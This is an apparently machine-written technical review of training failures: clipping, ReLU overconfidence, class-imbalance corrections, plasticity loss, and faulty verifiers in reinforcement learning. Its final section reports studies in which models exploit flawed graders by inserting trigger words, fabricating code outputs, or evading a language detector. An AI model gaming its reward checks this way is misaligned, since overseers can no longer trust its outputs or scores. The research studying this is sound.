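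In *AdaGC*, Wang, Li and colleagues (2025) identify two weaknesses of a fixed clipping threshold. Gradients usually shrink during training, so a threshold that suits the beginning is too loose later. One threshold for the whole network can also miss an outlier in a small group of weights, or shrink the update to every weight because of one such group. Their method, AdaGC, clips a group's gradient when it is more than about 4% above that group's recent average. Training Qwen3-1.7B, a small language model, produced 54 spikes with fixed clipping, 8 with ZClip, which adapts one threshold for the whole network, and 1 with AdaGC. Mixtral 8×1B had 52 spikes with fixed clipping and none with AdaGC.

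Accuracy improved less consistently. AdaGC's lead over fixed clipping on standard tests ranged from 0.01 to 1.95 percentage points across four models. On a fifth model, ERNIE, the lead was 2.5 points after 350 billion tokens, but that comparison used an Adam setting that makes training unusually sensitive to outliers. With a less sensitive setting, fixed clipping was 0.1 points behind. Clipping therefore seems to prevent spikes more reliably than it improves the model.

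Clipping changes the length of a gradient but not its direction, so it does little about a mislabelled example whose gradient is of ordinary size. *Reactive Optimizers* (2026) tested corrupted data by inserting four stretches of random images and labels into the training of an image classifier. OPAL, an AI agent that revises the optimizer during training, was not told about them. The first two stretches lowered test accuracy by 50 and 66 points, about as much as with ordinary optimizers. OPAL tried clipping, then wrote a filter that holds back batches whose loss is far above that of recent clean ones.

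Such filters can remove good data along with errors, because correct but rare examples can also have a high loss. These examples are often the most informative, which may be why leaving out 0.2% of tokens made Chen and colleagues' models worse.

Clipping also fails when the extreme values build up slowly. Chen and colleagues clipped gradients in all their runs, yet some models trained normally for a long time and then deteriorated permanently. Adam had gradually shifted all their logits in the same direction. This would be harmless in exact arithmetic, because softmax depends only on the differences between logits. But many models use a 16-bit number format called BF16, which can represent only every eighth whole number between 1,024 and 2,048. Logits of 0 and 1 give probabilities of 0.27 and 0.73. If they are shifted down to −1,025 and −1,024, BF16 rounds both to −1,024, and the probabilities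 become 0.5 and 0.5. This kind of collapse doesn't involve overfitting. Chen and colleagues compared runs with a BF16 last layer to runs with a 32-bit one. At the highest learning rate they tried, all five BF16 runs failed and none of the five 32-bit runs did. Replacing Adam with a simpler optimizer in the last layer also prevented the failure.

### Confidence far from the training data

Extreme inputs can also cause problems after training. *Why ReLU networks yield high-confidence predictions far away from the training data* (Hein, Andriushchenko and Bitterwolf, 2018) proved that a very common type of classifier becomes more confident as its inputs move further from its training data.

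The proof concerns networks built from ReLU units, which replace negative numbers with zero and leave positive ones unchanged. Such a network divides the input space into finitely many regions, and within each region every logit changes linearly with the input. Multiplying an input by an ever larger number $\alpha$ eventually moves it into a region that it never leaves. From then on, each logit changes at a constant rate as $\alpha$ grows. Unless the two highest rates are equal, the gap between the leading logit and the rest grows without limit, and the top class's softmax probability approaches 1. With two classes and a gap of $0.5\alpha$, confidence is 62% at $\alpha = 1$ and 99.3% at $\alpha = 10$.

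Temperature scaling cannot prevent this, because halving the logits only means that the input must be scaled up about twice as much to reach the same confidence. Hein and colleagues scaled up images of random noise until the classifier reached 99.9% confidence. The median factor was 1.5 for a classifier of handwritten digits and 8.1 for one trained on CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs in ten categories.

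The theorem does not directly apply to real images, because their brightness has a limited range and they cannot be scaled up forever. Classifiers can still be highly confident on unfamiliar images. The table gives the average confidence of three CIFAR-10 classifiers. The first had ordinary training. The second also learned to give equal probabilities to all classes on random noise. For the third, a search near each random image looked for the noise that made the classifier most confident, and the classifier learned to give equal probabilities on that noise.

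| Images | Ordinary training | With random noise | With worst-case noise |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 test photographs | 94.9% | 94.6% | 94.8% |
| House numbers | 80.0% | 32.7% | 26.3% |
| CIFAR-100, similar photographs of other things | 76.4% | 76.1% | 76.4% |
| Random noise | 82.5% | 10.0% | 10.0% |
| Worst-case noise | 100% | 98.5% | 11.2% |

Training on noise corrected overconfidence on noise and reduced it on images of house numbers, but made no difference for photographs that resemble the training data. Scaling up the inputs could still push the third classifier to 99.9% confidence, though the median factor needed rose to 45.

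Later work changed the network itself. *Preventing Arbitrarily High Confidence on Far-Away Data in Point-Estimated Discriminative Neural Networks* (Rashid, Hacker and colleagues, 2023) points out that layer normalisation, which rescales each example's internal values to a standard size, stops the logits from growing without limit. Batch normalisation may not, because it rescales by the statistics of the training data. The paper's own remedy adds a "none of these" class whose logit depends on the squares of the internal values, so that it overtakes the others when inputs are extreme enough. *Just One Layer Norm Guarantees Stable Extrapolation* (Ziomek, Whittle and Osborne, 2025) proves that a single normalised layer keeps the expected output of an infinitely wide network bounded for all inputs. Small real networks behaved the same way.

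A model can be nearly certain even when its logits are bounded. With two classes, a gap of 7 between the logits is enough for 99.9% confidence, and Chen and colleagues' model produced a logit of 782 even with normalisation layers.

Another approach is to treat the last layer's weights as uncertain and average the predictions over many plausible values. In the two-class example, suppose the gap is $s\alpha$, where the slope $s$ is normally distributed with a mean of 0.5 and a standard deviation of 0.5. About 16% of the plausible slopes are negative and favour the other class, so average confidence levels off at about 84% as $\alpha$ grows.

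*Bayesian meta-learning for modeling Alzheimer's disease progression* (Hoffmann and Klein, 2026) applies this approach to a case where the extreme input is time. Hoffmann and Klein trained models on brain scans from 2005–2008 and predicted the stage of disease for some of the same patients from 2016 onwards. They prove that an ordinary ReLU classifier becomes overconfident as the date moves away from the training period. Their averaged version did substantially better on the late scans, but the two late test sets were small, with 92 scans from 42 people and 11 scans from 11 people.

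Measuring how far an input lies from the training data does not always add much, although it seems a more direct solution. *ShiftGuard* (2026) combined an image classifier's confidence with a simple distance score and found no improvement in detecting errors. More sophisticated distance measures may do better.

### Rare classes and the prior-shift correction

When one class is much rarer than another, a model can give it low probabilities for a perfectly good reason. Suppose 1% of the scans in a training set show a tumour, and a new scan has features that are 20 times as common among scans with tumours as among scans without. Bayes' rule multiplies the odds before seeing the scan by the strength of the evidence:

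$$\frac{P(\text{tumour} \mid x)}{P(\text{no tumour} \mid x)} = \frac{1}{99} \times 20 = \frac{20}{99}$$

The probability of a tumour is 20/119, or 17%. If half the scans showed tumours, the same evidence would give odds of 20 to 1 and a probability of 95%. A model that was trained on the first population and outputs 17% is calibrated for that population and is not overfitted. It becomes underconfident about tumours only if a hospital uses it on patients half of whom have tumours.

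The correction is to remove the old class frequencies and put in the new ones. On the logit scale, for each class $c$,

$$z_c^{\text{new}} = z_c + \log \frac{\pi_c^{\text{new}}}{\pi_c^{\text{train}}}$$

where $\pi_c$ is the share of class $c$. In the example, the log-odds for a tumour rise from −1.6 by $\log 99 = 4.6$ to 3.0, which is 95%. Logit adjustment for equal classes subtracts $\log \pi_c^{\text{train}}$ from each logit, sometimes multiplied by a strength $\tau$. With two classes, this is the same as lowering the threshold for reporting a tumour from 50% to 1%.

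Reweighting aims for the same result during training by multiplying the loss on each rare example by a factor $w$. If the true probability of a tumour is $q$, the weighted cross-entropy is lowest at

$$p = \frac{wq}{wq + 1 - q}$$

With $q = 0.17$ and $w = 99$, this is again 95%. In practice the two methods can differ, because a flexible network that memorises every training label pushes the probability of each one towards 1, whatever its weight. Oversampling shows the rare examples more often, so it also brings back the problems of exact repetition.

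Logit adjustment can greatly improve accuracy when the classes are equally common in use. *Structured Proper Loss Geometries for Multiclass Classification* (2026) trained ten-class models on data in which the most common class had 30 times as many examples as the rarest, then tested them on equal numbers of each class. Accuracy was about 16% with ordinary cross-entropy and 63% with logit adjustment during training. The cross-entropy model had a small calibration error, but only because it gave all ten classes almost equal probabilities, which are nearly useless.

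*Too Sure to Be Safe* (2026) compared remedies for a system that detects rare anomalies in computer logs. When the original model was wrong, its average confidence was 99.6%. Resampling barely changed this, while reweighting lowered it to 71.8% and also improved the calibration error and the Brier score. That is still well above 50%, the lowest possible confidence in a choice between two options.

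An overall calibration score can hide such problems. If a rare class makes up 1% of the test data, a gap of 50 percentage points between confidence and accuracy on that class adds only about 0.005 to the expected calibration error. Developers therefore need to check calibration on rare classes separately.

### When rebalancing creates new errors

Adjusting a model as if its classes were equally common makes it overconfident about the rare class if that class is still rare in practice. If 1% of scans show a tumour, for example, the adjusted model reports a 95% chance of a tumour for scans when only 17% of them show one. Flagging scans above a threshold may still be sensible, since missing a tumour can be much worse than a false alarm.

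The correction also assumes that scans within each class look the same as before, and that someone knows the new class frequencies. *Online Bayesian Imbalanced Learning with Bregman-Calibrated Deep Networks* (2026) notes that ordinary calibration methods do not handle class frequencies that change during use. *Generalised Balanced Softmax* (2026) points out that the adjusted probabilities also depend on the original ones. If overfitting has doubled the logits in the tumour example, the log-odds are −3.2 instead of −1.6, and adding 4.6 gives a probability of 80% instead of 95%.

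Even with the right frequencies, one fixed correction per class cannot repair every error. *Beyond Logit Adjustment* (2026) considers an animal classifier trained on many more cats than leopards. Suppose the leopard logit is 1 below the cat logit on one leopard photograph, 4 below on another, and 2 below on a photograph of a cat. Raising the leopard logit by 1.5 corrects only the first photograph. Raising it by 5 corrects both leopard photographs but misclassifies the cat as a leopard. Because the model learned from so few leopards, its scores for them are unreliable as well as too low, and a constant can correct only the average error. The paper's method, REPAIR, varies the correction with the input and is fitted on separate examples.

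Class imbalance combines two problems. Unequal class frequencies shift the model's predicted probabilities, which Bayes' rule can correct. The shortage of rare examples also leaves the model uncertain about what the rare class looks like, and only more examples or more knowledge of that class can fix this.

### Farzulla's simulations of extreme penalties and narrow data

The preprint *Training Data and the Maladaptive Mind* (Farzulla, 2026) proposes that human trauma resembles what a neural network learns from poor training data. Two of its simulations concern extreme penalties and narrow experience.

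To represent severe punishment, Farzulla multiplied the loss on a few "trauma" examples by a penalty of 1, 10, 100 or 1,000. The gradients of these examples were then about 1.2, 12, 125 and 1,247 times as large, respectively, as those of normal examples. This result is almost true by definition, because multiplying a loss by a number multiplies its gradient by the same number. It does not establish the paper's claim that punishment spreads to unrelated behaviour.

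The test errors are more informative and count against that claim. With a penalty of 10,000, the error rate rose from about 5% to about 48% on inputs close to the penalised region, but stayed at about 5% elsewhere. The simulation was designed to test whether damage spreads through correlations between input features, but the strength of those correlations made no difference. The methods section describes 5,000 training examples with one penalised. In such a dataset, a weight of 10,000 makes that example count for twice as much as all the others together, so a large local error is unsurprising.

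To study the effect of narrow experience, Farzulla trained models on data from 2, 5 or 10 artificial "caregivers" and tested them on 50 new ones. Over ten runs, the average gap between test error and training error was 0.0161 with two caregivers and 0.0058 with ten. The difference between five and ten was not statistically significant. Farzulla treats each caregiver as one training example, so models with more caregivers also had more data, and the smaller gap could be due to variety, quantity or both.

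These simulations show that a heavily weighted example can distort a small network's answers to similar inputs, and that a model with very little data generalises poorly. They contain no data from children and cannot show that trauma works this way. Farzulla calls them "existence proofs" and acknowledges that they leave out genes, stress hormones and sensitive periods of development. The paper also cites a review of human studies that found small correlations, from 0.07 to 0.10, between physical punishment and later problems.

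## Networks that stop learning after early or repeated experience

Long training can leave a network unable to learn much from new data, even when the data are good. Researchers call this loss of plasticity. It differs from catastrophic forgetting, in which new training erases what a network learned earlier. Suppose a network learns to tell cats from houses, then trains on stop signs and school buses. It has forgotten if it can no longer recognise cats, and it has lost plasticity if it learns the signs and buses less well than a newly initialised network would. *Do Neural Networks Lose Plasticity in a Gradually Changing World?* (2026) distinguishes two forms of plasticity loss, one in which the network can no longer fit the new training examples and one in which it fits them but generalises poorly.

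### Heavy training on the first experiences

Much of the early evidence comes from reinforcement learning agents that reuse their experience. Such an agent acts in a simulated world and saves each step in a replay buffer as a transition, which records the situation, the action, the reward and the next situation. It then trains on random samples from the buffer. The replay ratio is the number of weight updates per step in the simulated world. A high ratio lets the agent learn more from each step, but it also trains the network more often on the same examples, as with repeated documents in pretraining.

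An agent trains most often on its earliest transitions because they have been in the replay buffer longest. *A Forget-and-Grow Strategy for Deep Reinforcement Learning Scaling in Continuous Control* (2025) proves that the number of times an agent samples its first transition grows with the logarithm of the total number of transitions, $N$. For the $k$-th transition, the expected count is roughly $\beta \ln(N/k)$, where $\beta$ is the replay ratio times the batch size. With $\beta = 256$ and a million transitions, the agent trains on the first one about 3,700 times and on the one at the halfway point about 180 times.

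In *The Primacy Bias in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2022), Nikishin, Schwarzer and colleagues describe a tendency they call the primacy bias, in which agents overfit early experience at the expense of later learning. In an extreme test, they used soft actor-critic (SAC), a common algorithm for controlling simulated robots, to make a four-legged robot run. One agent collected 100 transitions, was updated on them 100,000 times, and then resumed normal training at one update per step. It had still not recovered after almost a million new transitions.

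A second experiment tested whether bad data could explain an agent's failure. A SAC agent with nine updates per step performed poorly, but when its replay buffer was given to a newly initialised copy, the copy's performance quickly approached the best possible. The failing agent had collected good enough data, but its network could no longer learn from them.

One remedy is to reinitialise some or all of the network periodically while keeping the replay buffer. These resets raised the typical score of SAC, a reinforcement learning algorithm, from 501 to 656 across a set of control tasks. At 32 updates per step, SAC scored more than twice as high with resets as without them.

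### Value estimates that grow without limit

Later work questioned whether overfitting was the cause. SAC contains a network called the critic, which estimates an action's Q-value, the total future reward it will bring, with later rewards counting for less. The critic learns to match a target that includes its own estimate for the next step:

$$\text{target} = r + \gamma\, Q(s', a')$$

Here $r$ is the reward, $\gamma$ is the discount factor, and $a'$ is the action the agent would take in the next situation $s'$. If the agent has never tried $a'$ in $s'$, it has no data to correct the estimate.

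Hussing, Voelcker and colleagues (2024), in *Dissecting Deep RL with High Update Ratios*, repeated the heavy early training on a simpler task, with 1,000 transitions and up to 100,000 updates. The Q-values grew far out of range. More early updates delayed learning, but agents could still learn with enough time and new data. Some runs got stuck with internal representations that used few dimensions. The Q-values also diverged in ordinary training at 32 updates per step, at arbitrary times and on the training data. This differs from overfitting, because an overfitted critic should be accurate on its training data.

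A critic with a single weight $w$ shows how it can happen. Let the estimate be $w$ for an action in the buffer and $2w$ for the untried next action, because the network represents that action with a number twice as large. If the reward is always 0, the right value of $w$ is 0. With $\gamma = 0.99$ and learning rate $\alpha$, each update gives

$$w \leftarrow w + \alpha(0.99 \times 2w - w) = (1 + 0.98\alpha)\,w$$

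At $\alpha = 0.01$, any initial error grows about 17,000-fold in 1,000 updates. If both actions had representations of size 1, each update would multiply the error by $1 - 0.01\alpha$, so it would slowly shrink.

Hussing and colleagues' remedy, which follows the same logic, divides the output of the critic's last hidden layer by its length, so that the output always has length 1. After 100,000 early updates, an agent with this change began learning immediately. Across 15 control tasks, it did about as well with eight updates per step as ordinary SAC with resets did with 32.

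Resets still improved the normalised agents at 32 updates per step, so divergence does not explain everything. *A Forget-and-Grow Strategy* also found that a SAC agent overfitted its early data despite repeated resets. After a reset, the old transitions are still in the buffer, and the new network trains on them again. Both explanations have support, and which matters more probably depends on the task.

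### Units that stop responding

Other research looks at individual units, the small computing elements in each layer. If a large update makes the weighted sum entering a ReLU unit negative for every example, the unit always outputs zero, and the gradient on its incoming weights is also zero. Gradient descent then cannot reactivate the unit unless its inputs change.

In *The Dormant Neuron Phenomenon in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Sokar, Agarwal and colleagues, 2023), the score of unit $i$ is its average activity relative to the average for its layer of $H$ units:

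$$s_i = \frac{\mathbb{E}\,|h_i(x)|}{\frac{1}{H}\sum_k \mathbb{E}\,|h_k(x)|}$$

A unit is dormant if its score is at or below a threshold, such as 0 or 0.1. Sokar and colleagues trained DQN, a standard game-playing algorithm, on 17 Atari games at replay ratios from 0.25 to 2. The share of dormant units grew during training, and grew faster at higher replay ratios.

To find out why units go dormant, the researchers trained an image classifier on 10,000 pictures for 100 epochs. The number of dormant units fell when the labels stayed fixed, but when they shuffled the labels every 20 epochs, it jumped at each shuffle. Agents learning from a fixed set of game recordings also accumulated dormant units, but not when the researchers fixed the targets too. Changing targets therefore seem to matter more than changing inputs. In reinforcement learning, the targets change constantly because they depend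 on the network's own estimates.

Removing the dormant units did not change an agent's performance, so they were contributing almost nothing. But when Sokar and colleagues trained a network with many dormant units on a new task, imitating a successful agent, it got worse as training went on, while a newly initialised network kept improving. This comparison does not show that dormancy caused the difference, because the old network's other weights had changed too.

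*Measure gradients, not activations!* (2025) reports that reviving dormant units did not restore learning in newer agents with a more modern architecture. A unit's activity is its current output, which doesn't show how readily its weights can change.

### Thousands of tasks in a row

In *Loss of plasticity in deep continual learning* (2024), Dohare, Hernandez-Garcia and colleagues showed that supervised networks have the same problem. They split ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs, into a long series of two-class tasks. For each task, the network made 250 passes over 1,200 images and was then tested on 200 others. The tasks were equally hard on average, so a lasting fall in accuracy meant worse learning. Well-tuned networks reached up to 88% on early tasks. By the 2,000th, they did about as well as, or worse than, a linear network, which has no hidden layers. An earlier version,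 *Maintaining Plasticity in Deep Continual Learning* (2023), reports a fall from 89% to 77%.

Another experiment added classes five at a time to an image classifier's training data. At first the classifier did better than one retrained from scratch at each stage. This advantage disappeared after 40 classes, and with all 100 classes the classifier was 5% less accurate than the retrained one. The classifier kept training on all the old classes, which largely rules out forgetting as the cause.

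Plasticity loss can also occur when the task never changes. A simulated ant trained with PPO, a widely used reinforcement learning algorithm, improved for about 3 million steps, but then its true performance collapsed and did not recover. After 20 million steps, it failed every episode.

Dohare and colleagues examined networks that learned 800 versions of a digit-recognition task, each with the pixels rearranged differently. Up to 25% of the units died with ordinary gradient descent, and about 60% with the Adam optimizer. The weights also grew steadily, which can slow learning because the same update changes a larger weight by a smaller percentage. Adding 0.01 changes a weight of 1 by 1%, but a weight of 10 by only 0.1%.

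The representations also used fewer dimensions. The effective rank of a layer measures how evenly its activity spreads over different directions. It is the exponential of an entropy:

$$\text{erank} = \exp\left(-\sum_k p_k \log p_k\right)$$

where $p_k$ is the share of direction $k$, computed from the singular values of the layer's activity. Two equal directions give an effective rank of 2, and a split of 99% to 1% gives 1.06. A low rank may be fine for the current task but a poor starting point for the next, because most units then duplicate one another.

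None of these measurements settles the cause of plasticity loss. Dropout, which randomly switches off units during training, made plasticity loss worse without much changing any of the measurements. *Spectral Collapse Drives Loss of Plasticity in Deep Continual Learning* (2025) proposes loss of curvature as a common cause: the loss function becomes almost flat in most directions, so gradients there give little guidance. *Preserving Plasticity in Continual Learning via Dynamical Isometry* (2026) starts from the observation that a good random initialisation lets gradient descent progress quickly on many tasks, and that training can destroy this advantage.

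### Language models

The effect in language models looks real but small so far. Hernandez-Garcia, Figliolia and Millidge (2026), in *Can Scale Save Us From Plasticity Loss in Large Language Models?*, trained eight models of 5 to 314 million parameters on a repeating cycle of eight languages, with 5 billion tokens of each language per cycle. After each cycle, they trained a copy of the model on Vietnamese, measured how quickly its loss fell, and discarded the copy. Learning other languages at first made Vietnamese easier to learn, by more than 1.5% for the largest model, but every model eventually began to learn it more slowly. Three small models did so even when all eight languages were mixed together throughout, so the slowdown doesn't require abrupt changes of task.

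Larger models lasted longer. If $P$ is the number of parameters, excluding those that represent the vocabulary, the decline began after about

$$T = 1.3 \times 10^{-5}\, P^{0.83}$$

blocks of 5 billion tokens. Doubling the model's size therefore delays the decline by a factor of about 1.8. For a model with 8 billion parameters, the formula gives about 10 trillion tokens, and Meta trained Llama-3-8B on 15 trillion. That extrapolates to a model 25 times as large as any in the experiment, so it is only a rough indication. Weight growth, dormant units and changes in the models' attention layers did not consistently track the decline.

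Springer, Goyal and colleagues (2025), in *Overtrained Language Models Are Harder to Fine-Tune*, found a related problem in a larger model. OLMo-1B kept improving between 2.3 and 3 trillion tokens of pretraining, but after both versions were fine-tuned to follow instructions, the 3-trillion version scored up to 3% lower than the 2.3-trillion version on a test of instruction-following and about 2% lower on science questions. Models with 7 billion parameters did not show this effect up to 3 trillion tokens. In small models, they also added random noise of a fixed size to the weights, and it did more damage the longer the model had trained. Fine-tuning also disturbs the weights, so much of this harm is forgetting rather than an inability to learn.

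Excessive fine-tuning can also limit later reinforcement learning. In *When RL Fails after SFT*, Liu, Liu and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned a 4-billion-parameter model on mathematics for 2 or 32 epochs, then trained both versions with GRPO. The longer fine-tuning cut the entropy of the model's token choices from 0.184 to 0.024. The table gives average scores that weight familiar and unfamiliar kinds of test equally.

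| Starting model | Before reinforcement learning | After |
|---|---|---|
| 2 epochs | 9.1 | 17.0 |
| 32 epochs | 10.0 | 14.9 |
| 32 epochs, then partial reset | 5.4 | 17.5 |

The 32-epoch model scored slightly better before reinforcement learning and clearly worse after it, so a developer who relied on the earlier scores would have chosen the wrong model. For the partial reset, Liu and colleagues averaged the model's weights with those of the original base model, then restored the base weights of the few units that contributed most to its overconfident predictions. The reset nearly halved the score at first, and it requires access to the base model. Averaging alone gave 17.0, so most of the benefit came from averaging. The differences were much smaller in an 8-billion-parameter model that learned to use tools, which scored 53.8 after moderate fine-tuning, 52.5 after excessive fine-tuning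 and 53.9 after the partial reset.

### What each remedy costs

**Periodic resets.** The engineer chooses which layers to reinitialise and how often, keeps the replay buffer, and lets the agent relearn from it. Nikishin and colleagues reset SAC's whole network every 200,000 steps, but only the last layer of an Atari agent. Performance drops after every reset, and relearning takes extra computation. The method needs the stored data and fails if the agent has found nothing useful before the reset. Hussing and colleagues found that SAC with resets did no better than random actions on a set of difficult tasks with a simulated dog. *AltNet* (2025) avoids the drop in performance with a twin network that takes control after each reset, but requires maintaining two networks. Some deployed models that adapt without labels also use resets.

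**Replacing little-used units.** Sokar and colleagues' method, ReDo, checks for dormant units every 1,000 steps. It gives each one new random incoming weights and sets its outgoing weights to zero, so the network's output hardly changes. On the Atari games at a replay ratio of 1, this worked better than resets or weight decay. Replacing random or highly active units instead ruined performance. Dohare and colleagues' version, continual backpropagation, keeps a running average of each unit's usefulness:

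$$u_i \leftarrow 0.99\,u_i + 0.01\,|h_i| \sum_k |w_{ik}|$$

where $h_i$ is the unit's output and $w_{ik}$ are its outgoing weights. The method replaces the least useful units at a very low rate, about one every 200 updates in a layer of 512, and protects new units until they have had time to learn. It removed the plasticity loss in the 100-class experiment. The engineer has to tune the replacement rate and the protection period, and the ant also needed a small penalty on large weights.

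Weight decay, a form of weight regularisation, kept accuracy rising over at least 5,000 ImageNet tasks. In the ant experiment, however, it left the weights so small that the agent could not settle on good behaviour. A variant called Shrink and Perturb also adds random noise, which can revive dead units. Too much noise makes plasticity loss worse, and too little has no effect.

A language model that scores worse before fine-tuning can perform better after it. Han, Bordt and colleagues (2026), in *Weight Decay Improves Language Model Plasticity*, pretrained models of up to 4 billion parameters with different amounts of weight decay, then fine-tuned them. In a 1-billion-parameter model with a long pretraining run, the usual weight decay of 0.1 gave the lowest pretraining loss, but 0.3 gave the best results after fine-tuning on reasoning tasks. With shorter pretraining, 1.0 gave the best results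 after fine-tuning in all four models.

**Normalisation.** Normalising a layer's values or weights doesn't interrupt training and takes little extra computing. *Scaling DRL for Decision Making* (2025), a survey, describes a combination of batch and weight normalisation that allows five updates per step without resets, and lists Hussing and colleagues' method as working at up to 32 updates per step. But normalisation does not always preserve plasticity. In the rearranged-digit tasks, one form of normalisation improved accuracy at first and then led to a sharper decline than ordinary training.

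## Wrong answers that are rewarded

A network also learns from mistaken grades. In reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR), a verifier's false positives reward wrong answers, and its false negatives reject right ones. *Checking the Checkers* (Gupta and Joshi, 2026) reviews 58 studies of such errors. Programs that compare answers with an answer key mostly err by rejecting right answers, often because of formatting. In one audit of about 226,000 rejected answers, 38.5% were right. Small sets of software tests mostly err by accepting wrong programs. Language models used as judges also tend to accept too many answers, and some approve a reply consisting of a single colon.

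### Random errors and repeated errors

Suppose a model must write a function that returns the absolute value of a number, but the tests use only positive numbers. A program that returns its input unchanged passes every time, so it earns the same reward of 1 as a correct program. If the wrong program is easier to write, training can settle on it. Now suppose the tests are thorough, but a fault makes them accept wrong programs at random 10% of the time. The wrong program then earns an average reward of 0.1, while a correct one still earns 1, so training favours the correct one in the long run.

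Rad, Filom and colleagues (2026), in *Rate or Fate?*, worked out when training succeeds despite random errors. The true-positive rate (TPR) is the share of right answers that the verifier accepts, and the false-positive rate (FPR) is the share of wrong answers that it accepts. A right answer earns TPR on average and a wrong one earns FPR, so the difference between them is

$$J = \text{TPR} - \text{FPR}$$

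GRPO subtracts the group's mean reward, which leaves this difference unchanged, and divides by the standard deviation $\sigma$. The average advantage of right answers is therefore $J/\sigma$ higher than that of wrong ones. If $p$ is the probability of a wrong answer and $\eta$ the learning rate, then

$$\frac{dp}{dt} = -\eta\, \frac{J}{\sigma}\, p^2 (1-p)^2$$

Only $J$ can be negative, so its sign determines the direction of learning. Wrong answers die out if $J$ is positive and take over if it is negative, and the model drifts if $J$ is zero. The size of $J$ affects the speed of learning. A verifier that accepts 80% of right answers and 30% of wrong ones has a $J$ of $0.8 - 0.3 = 0.5$, and Rad and colleagues estimate that training with it takes about twice as many steps as with a perfect verifier. When they trained a 3-billion-parameter model to write Python with random grading errors, accuracy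 rose for positive $J$ and fell for negative $J$, as predicted.

Two verifiers with the same $J$ can still lead to different training results. In an experiment from *The Illusion of Diversity* (2026), accepting 10% of wrong answers lowered a small model's average score on six tests from 48.4% to 46.8%, while rejecting 10% of right answers lowered it only to 47.8%. The formula for the advantage gap, $J/\sigma$, suggests one reason. If 90% of a model's answers are wrong, the gap is 1.8 when the verifier accepts 20% of wrong answers and 2.9 when it rejects 20% of right ones. If 90% are right, the two numbers swap, so accepting wrong answers slows learning most on hard problems.

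The result assumes enough training time and no KL anchor, the penalty for moving away from the starting model. El Mansouri, Izzati and colleagues (2025) prove in *Noise-corrected GRPO* that with this penalty, random errors lower the accuracy at which training settles. Some models also tolerate errors much less well than the theory predicts. In an experiment described by Gupta and Joshi, Qwen2.5-7B reached 72% on a mathematics test when the rewards for 40% of the questions were reversed, compared with 76% without errors. Llama-3.1-8B collapsed when 30% were reversed, even though $J$ was still 0.4.

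### Delay, plateau and collapse

In *Delay, Plateau, or Collapse*, Egashira, Vero and colleagues (2026) planted errors in an otherwise exact verifier. Some errors were random. Others depended on features of the answer, such as its wording, so a model could learn to trigger or avoid them. The researchers trained two models from different families, Qwen3-1.7B and OLMo3-7B, on sums such as 332.419 − 993.538 + 740.756. Training ran for up to 500 steps, and at each step the model answered 64 new problems four times. The table gives accuracy on 500 new sums.

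| Verifier | Qwen3-1.7B | OLMo3-7B |
|---|---|---|
| (Before training) | 20.6% | 16.2% |
| No errors | 85.6% | 93.5% |
| Accepts half of wrong answers at random | 82.2% | 87.4% |
| Rejects half of right answers at random | 84.1% | 80.0% |
| Rejects right answers in a common format | 85.2% | 93.0% |
| Accepts wrong answers within 10% of the right one | 69.2% | 54.3% |
| Accepts any answer containing "Certainly" | 64.3% | 54.3% |
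| Accepts any answer containing "python" | 0.6% | 2.0% |

Random errors and false negatives slowed learning, but accuracy usually ended close to its normal level, although OLMo finished 13.5 points lower when the verifier rejected half of its right answers at random. Even a verifier that rejected every answer in English only delayed learning. Qwen learned to answer in Chinese, OLMo learned to get past the language detector by inserting repetitive English words, and both then improved at arithmetic.

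Accepting near misses caused accuracy to stall well below its normal level after an initial rise. By about step 50, nearly all the remaining wrong answers were close enough for the verifier to accept. Almost every answer in a group then earned the same reward, so GRPO had nothing to reinforce.

Egashira and colleagues also halved the range of accepted answers, so that it lay entirely above or below the correct one. The verifier made fewer errors at the start of training, but the models ended up less accurate, especially OLMo, so the initial error rate is a poor predictor of how much accuracy suffers. A model trained with a one-sided range probably learns to overestimate or underestimate.

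### Why "Certainly" and "python" had different effects

When the verifier rewarded "Certainly", the models started their answers with the word and then mostly calculated correctly. When it rewarded "python", they wrote Python-like code that was never run and made up its output instead of doing the calculation. One such answer to the sum above was −33.05, while the correct answer was 79.637. Both habits earned the full reward.

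The researchers capture this difference with a measure they call conditional advantage. They grade every answer with the exact verifier, compute its advantage, and average the advantages $A_1, \dots, A_n$ of the $n$ answers that contain the trigger:

$$C = \frac{A_1 + A_2 + \dots + A_n}{n}$$

Suppose two of four answers to a problem are right. The right ones have an advantage of +1 and the wrong ones −1. If the trigger appears in both right answers and one wrong answer, its conditional advantage is 1/3. If it appears only in the wrong answers, its conditional advantage is −1.

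To test the measure, Egashira and colleagues trained 51 copies of OLMo, each with a verifier that accepted any answer containing a particular three-word phrase. Four of these phrases show the pattern.

| Phrase | Conditional advantage | Share of answers before training | Accuracy after training |
|---|---|---|---|
| "to the result" | 0.27 | 12.1% | 68% |
| "add the first" | 0.21 | 5.1% | 72% |
| "reason step by" | −0.13 | 12.8% | 2% |
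| "let me verify" | −0.14 | 5.9% | 89% |

Phrases with a positive conditional advantage led to plateaus, because they spread along with correct calculations. Phrases with a negative conditional advantage were harmful only if they were common at the start. The model rewarded for "reason step by" ended up repeating the prompt instead of answering. "Let me verify" was rarer and disappeared as the model learned to calculate correctly. Similarly, an instruction-tuned Qwen model that never wrote "python" learned normally from the verifier that rewarded the word.

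The damage also depended on how often the verifier rewarded the error. When it accepted "python" answers only 80% of the time, training was much slower but did not collapse completely. Qwen's accuracy fell at first, began to recover after about step 100, and ended below its normal level. At 50%, the models did not learn to give these answers, and training was close to normal. If the error is always accepted, a made-up output and a right answer both get a reward of 1. At 50%, the made-up output gets only 0.5 on average, so training favours right answers as long as the model still produces some. Rewarding errors less often also reduced the plateaus from "Certainly" and near misses.

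The main pattern was the same with three random seeds and in a 32-billion-parameter OLMo model. But all these experiments used a single arithmetic task and errors the researchers designed.

### Gaps in real software tests

Zhang (2026), in *When the Reward Suite Is Leaky*, studied the errors in tests that developers use. MBPP is a collection of short Python exercises with about three tests each, and MBPP+ adds about 105 tests per exercise. Zhang trained Qwen2.5-Coder-1.5B-Instruct on 250 exercises for 400 steps, rewarding programs that passed the original tests in one version of the experiment and the extra tests in the other. Each version was run with five random seeds.

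The original tests gave 8.37 percentage points more reward. About 15% of the programs they rewarded failed the extra tests, and Zhang examined all 2,821 of these failures. By Zhang's count, 47.6% of them were truly wrong, though the uncertainty range is wide (36% to 61%) because the errors clustered in a few exercises. Most of the others failed for reasons such as time limits, invalid test inputs or extra tests that rejected correct code.

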